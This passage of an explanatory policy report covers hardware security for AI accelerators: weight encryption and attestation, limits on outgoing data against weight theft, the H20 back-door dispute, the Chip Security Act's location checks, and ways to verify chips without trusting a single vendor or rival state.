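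In *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), OpenAI called for research and investment in GPUs that can prove their identity and integrity cryptographically, and in keeping model weights encrypted until they reach the GPU. A lab could then encrypt a model for a particular group of GPUs, so a thief who copied the file couldn't use it on other GPUs.

Anthropic has to protect weights on several kinds of accelerator, some of which customers can't attest. Its 2025 research on confidential inference includes a workaround for those accelerators. A small trusted program runs in a protected virtual machine, handles the decrypted data and loads only approved code onto the accelerator. Anthropic would have less software to trust, but it would still have to trust the accelerator and its connection to the host.

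Anthropic also described limits on outgoing data when it activated stronger security measures in May 2025. Model weights are large, so limiting the rate at which data can leave makes them slow to steal. If a model took up one terabyte and the lab let one megabyte a second leave its secure network, a thief using all of that capacity would need more than 11 days to copy the whole model. The limit also works against a Trojan in the accelerator, provided that the data has to leave through equipment the attacker doesn't control. Anthropic excluded the most sophisticated state attackers from the threats these measures were meant to stop.

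A lab using OpenAI's approach depends heavily on secure chip provisioning, because anyone who copied a GPU's secret at the factory could decrypt weights meant for that GPU. The server that releases the lab's keys also becomes an obvious target. The lab should therefore run that server itself, keep its own list of accepted chips, and release keys only to machines whose chips are on the list and that pass attestation.

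### Who decides which chips are acceptable

OpenAI's proposal annoyed some open-source developers, who feared that signed GPUs would let manufacturers and large labs control who may run AI. Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, raised a similar concern in 2003, when he warned that companies could use attestation to refuse service to computers running software they disliked. He proposed an "owner override", which would let the owner make a computer report whatever the owner chose.

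This would work well for a home computer, whose owner is usually also its user. On a rented accelerator it would defeat the purpose of attestation, because the owner is the cloud provider that the customer wants to check. Supporters of attestation are therefore right that cloud customers need reports the provider can't forge.

The critics are right, however, that if labs release their models only to chips certified by NVIDIA, a new chipmaker will have to persuade every lab to accept its root key before it can compete. Owners of second-hand GPUs could also lose access to models if NVIDIA stopped certifying old firmware. Labs can reduce these problems by publishing their conditions for accepting a manufacturer and letting owners add their own endorsements. The manufacturer would then vouch for a chip's origin, and each customer would decide how to use that information.

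### China's questions about the H20

Governments are also concerned that a manufacturer may have to obey its home government. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA over the H20, an accelerator NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. Fortune (2025) reports that the regulator demanded that NVIDIA explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks" and provide supporting documents. It was worried that someone could track H20s and turn them off remotely.

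The regulator based this partly on American proposals. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, it cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking features and said that American AI experts had described NVIDIA's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. The regulator does not appear to have published technical evidence that the H20 contained such features.

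In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, NVIDIA denies that its chips have back doors that would let someone access or control them remotely. It also argues against adding back doors or kill switches, which would allow a chip to be disabled remotely. NVIDIA points out that hospitals, air-traffic radar and many other services use its GPUs. Anyone who stole the means to activate a kill switch could disable those GPUs. NVIDIA gives the example of the Clipper Chip, a US encryption device from the 1990s with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. It rejects the comparison with remotely wiping a lost phone, because the phone's owner controls that feature.

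NVIDIA's argument is strong against a single secret command that works on every chip, but weaker against expiring licences, which Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed in 2024 to enforce export rules. A chip would stop working, or slow down, unless its owner renewed the licence. A thief with the licensing key could keep smuggled chips running but couldn't switch off anyone else's before their licences expired. An outage or a hostile licensing authority could still stop large numbers of legitimate chips.

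Attestation couldn't settle the matter for China, because a report from an H20 would show that it was running firmware approved by NVIDIA, the company whose trustworthiness is in question. Outsiders can't check NVIDIA's denial while most of that firmware is closed. NVIDIA also has the signing keys it would need to release firmware with a disabling function, although the owner would normally have to install it. Most manufacturers have this power over their products, and it isn't evidence of a back door. A government that finds it unacceptable needs to control updates and have the code reviewed, or buy different chips.

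### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

The American proposals that worried China have since moved closer to becoming law. The Chip Security Act is meant to detect smuggled accelerators by requiring exporters to show that their chips have not gone to banned destinations. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro Computer with diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

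On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence act for fiscal year 2027. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reports that the text includes the Chip Security Act and two other bills on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. As of 9 December the defence act was not law. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the House Rules Committee was due to consider it that day, with final votes in both chambers to follow.

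The details below come from the version that Representative Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered in June. Negotiators may have changed some of them. The Commerce Department would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported data-centre accelerators. This could be any of the following:

- periodic audits at the site where the chips are supposed to be
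- periodic statements from a US company, or another company that the department considers reliable, that it can account for all the chips
- location checks that measure how quickly a chip answers a message
- another method that the department finds convincing

Huizenga's wording would also require the department to study stronger methods, including ways to prevent unauthorised use, and the department could make some of them compulsory. The wording does not direct it to require a kill switch, a mechanism that restricts where a chip works, or physical changes to the hardware, but doesn't clearly forbid it to consider them later. Representative Bill Foster's original 2025 plan went further and would have stopped unlicensed chips from starting, according to Reuters.

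#### How a location check works

A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs it and replies. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance:

d ≤ c × t / 2

Here t is the round-trip time and c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets a valid answer in 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. Hainan island, in southern China, is more than 1,800 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so the chip can't be there.

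A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because an ordinary network fault can delay a message. The chip also has to sign quickly. If signing took 100 milliseconds and the landmark couldn't reliably subtract that time, the check would show only that the chip was within 15,000 kilometres.

A smuggler can't shorten the delay by forwarding the message to China. But someone who extracted the chip's key could answer from an ordinary computer near the landmark. The smuggler could also disconnect the chip. Inspectors would then know it had stopped answering, but would have to find out whether it was broken, stored or stolen. The location check doesn't disable the chip in any of these cases.

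The same method could help customers who have nothing to do with export controls. An ordinary attestation report doesn't show where a machine is, so a lab could use landmarks to confirm that its rented GPUs are near the guarded data centre it is paying for.

#### Arguments for and against

Supporters say the technology already exists. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, points to working prototypes on H100s and to NVIDIA's statement that software-based checks are "technically feasible to develop". It accuses trade associations of circular reasoning for wanting proof that the system works worldwide before they accept the law that would lead companies to deploy it.

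The costs of verifying chip location look small compared with the price of the chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. A firmware update might cost less than $1 million, and worldwide coverage would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million per year in total. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the government would spend about $12 million from 2026 to 2031, if Congress provides the money.

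The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, who cosponsored the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review. He has nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. But The Decoder reports that NVIDIA has also been developing software that lets data-centre operators monitor their GPUs and could also be used to locate them. This makes it hard to accept that tracking is infeasible.

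It is less certain whether location verification would resist determined smugglers. A prototype on a cooperative machine shows that the timing works, but not what happens when the owner tries to cheat. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, criticised an earlier draft for not explaining how to verify a location if someone has compromised the chip's trusted execution environment, or how to handle forged signals.

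Industry also argues, reasonably, that foreign customers may prefer Huawei's chips to American ones that report their location, even if the reports contain no data from the customers' work. Customers can't easily confirm that the software does nothing more. Publishing its code would help, because they fear closed firmware as much as location reporting.

On-site audits avoid some of these problems and suit isolated sites, whose chips can't reply to a landmark server. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, supports tracking but objects that the bill calls only for "periodic" audits. A company that knows when inspectors are coming can borrow chips to fill the gaps in its racks. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, wants random visits. These would be a cheap improvement, and the Commerce Department could probably require them without a change to the law.

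### Ways to rely less on one vendor

The US government wants vendors to have no power to disable its systems, China wants the same assurance from NVIDIA, and labs want to check the hardware that holds their model weights. All of them would benefit from not having to rely on any single company's word. Proposals to make this possible are at very different stages.

| Approach | Present state | Dependence that would remain |
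|---|---|---|
| Open root-of-trust designs | Published and tested code, with no publicly confirmed use in a particular AI accelerator | The rest of the chip, and the factory |
| Several verifiers | Available now for NVIDIA's GPUs | Shared certificates and reference values |
| Independent chip sampling | Laboratory demonstrations on older chips | Rare alterations and anything the method can't see |
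| Separate guarantee processors | Proposed designs, with no complete system publicly demonstrated on a modern accelerator | The new processor and its enclosure |

**Open designs** let rivals, governments and universities examine the same code. They are most useful for the root of trust because it is small and everything else depends on it. Opening the firmware that runs on the accelerator would further reduce how much users must trust the manufacturer, especially if outsiders could compile it and reproduce the published hash. Manufacturers have commercial reasons to refuse, but a large government customer could ask for private access to the code and the right to compile it.

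**Using several verifiers** protects a customer against a fault or a dishonest employee at one of them. Suppose each verifier wrongly accepts 1% of bad machines and their mistakes are independent. A customer who requires two verifiers to agree would accept only 0.01% of bad machines. But if each verifier is unavailable 1% of the time, the customer would be unable to start work about 2% of the time. With three verifiers, any two of which must agree, the customer would accept about 0.03% of bad machines and be unable to start work about 0.03% of the time.

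Verifiers' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because every verifier relies on NVIDIA's reference values. A 0.5% chance of a wrong value would outweigh the benefit of a second or third verifier. Customers gain more from a second source of evidence, such as their own delivery records or an outside review of the firmware, than from another verifier that uses the same values.

**Independent sampling** would test the designer's and foundry's claims about the silicon. A laboratory could buy chips through ordinary distributors, so the manufacturer wouldn't know which ones it would examine. In 2023 the hardware engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang demonstrated a cheaper alternative to electron microscopes, using infrared light to look through the back of a chip without destroying it. The images are too coarse to show individual transistors in a modern chip, but they could help expose a crude substitution.

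A more ambitious idea is the **guarantee processor**, which James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues proposed in 2025. This separate, openly designed processor would sit beside the accelerator and control what goes in and out. It could enforce rules, such as a limit on which other chips the accelerator may communicate with, and sign a record of what happened. A tamper-resistant enclosure would surround both chips. Changing the rules could require signatures from several parties, so neither the manufacturer nor any single government could act alone.

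The design would divide authority more fairly, but it would also add another component that could fail or contain a Trojan. The processor would have to handle very heavy traffic without slowing the accelerator. Its enclosure would face the cooling and repair problems that make whole servers hard to seal. A processor that can block the accelerator could also be used as a kill switch, whatever its designers intend. Buyers would need to know who could change its rules and what it would do if it lost contact with them.

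### Verification between rivals

The hardest case is an agreement between states that each suspect the other of cheating. If the United States and China agreed to limit the training of large models, neither would accept reports from a chip that only the other could inspect. An American root of trust might contain a back door for spying, and a Chinese one might hide training that broke the agreement.

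Baker and colleagues' RAND paper considers verifying such agreements with several independent layers, so that a cheater would have to defeat more than one. Some layers don't require trust in the accelerator. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes recording fingerprints of the traffic that enters and leaves a cluster, which inspectors could compare with the operator's account of the work. This is still a research proposal, and getting rivals to install the equipment would be a diplomatic problem as well as a technical one.

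A simple checking device would be easier to inspect than an accelerator because its makers can use an older manufacturing process. The Bochum inspectors found every change to their 90-nanometre chip, so a small device made with that process would be practical to inspect. But old circuits are slow, so engineers would have to split fast network traffic among many of them or check only a sample of it.

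The two states could also agree that one side makes 20 supposedly identical devices, the other picks ten at random and takes them apart, and both watch the installation of the rest. If the maker altered all 20, a reliable inspection of even one would reveal it. If the maker altered only one, the inspectors would have a 50% chance of picking it. The states would therefore want several devices from different makers to monitor the same connection, so that one altered device couldn't hide anything on its own.
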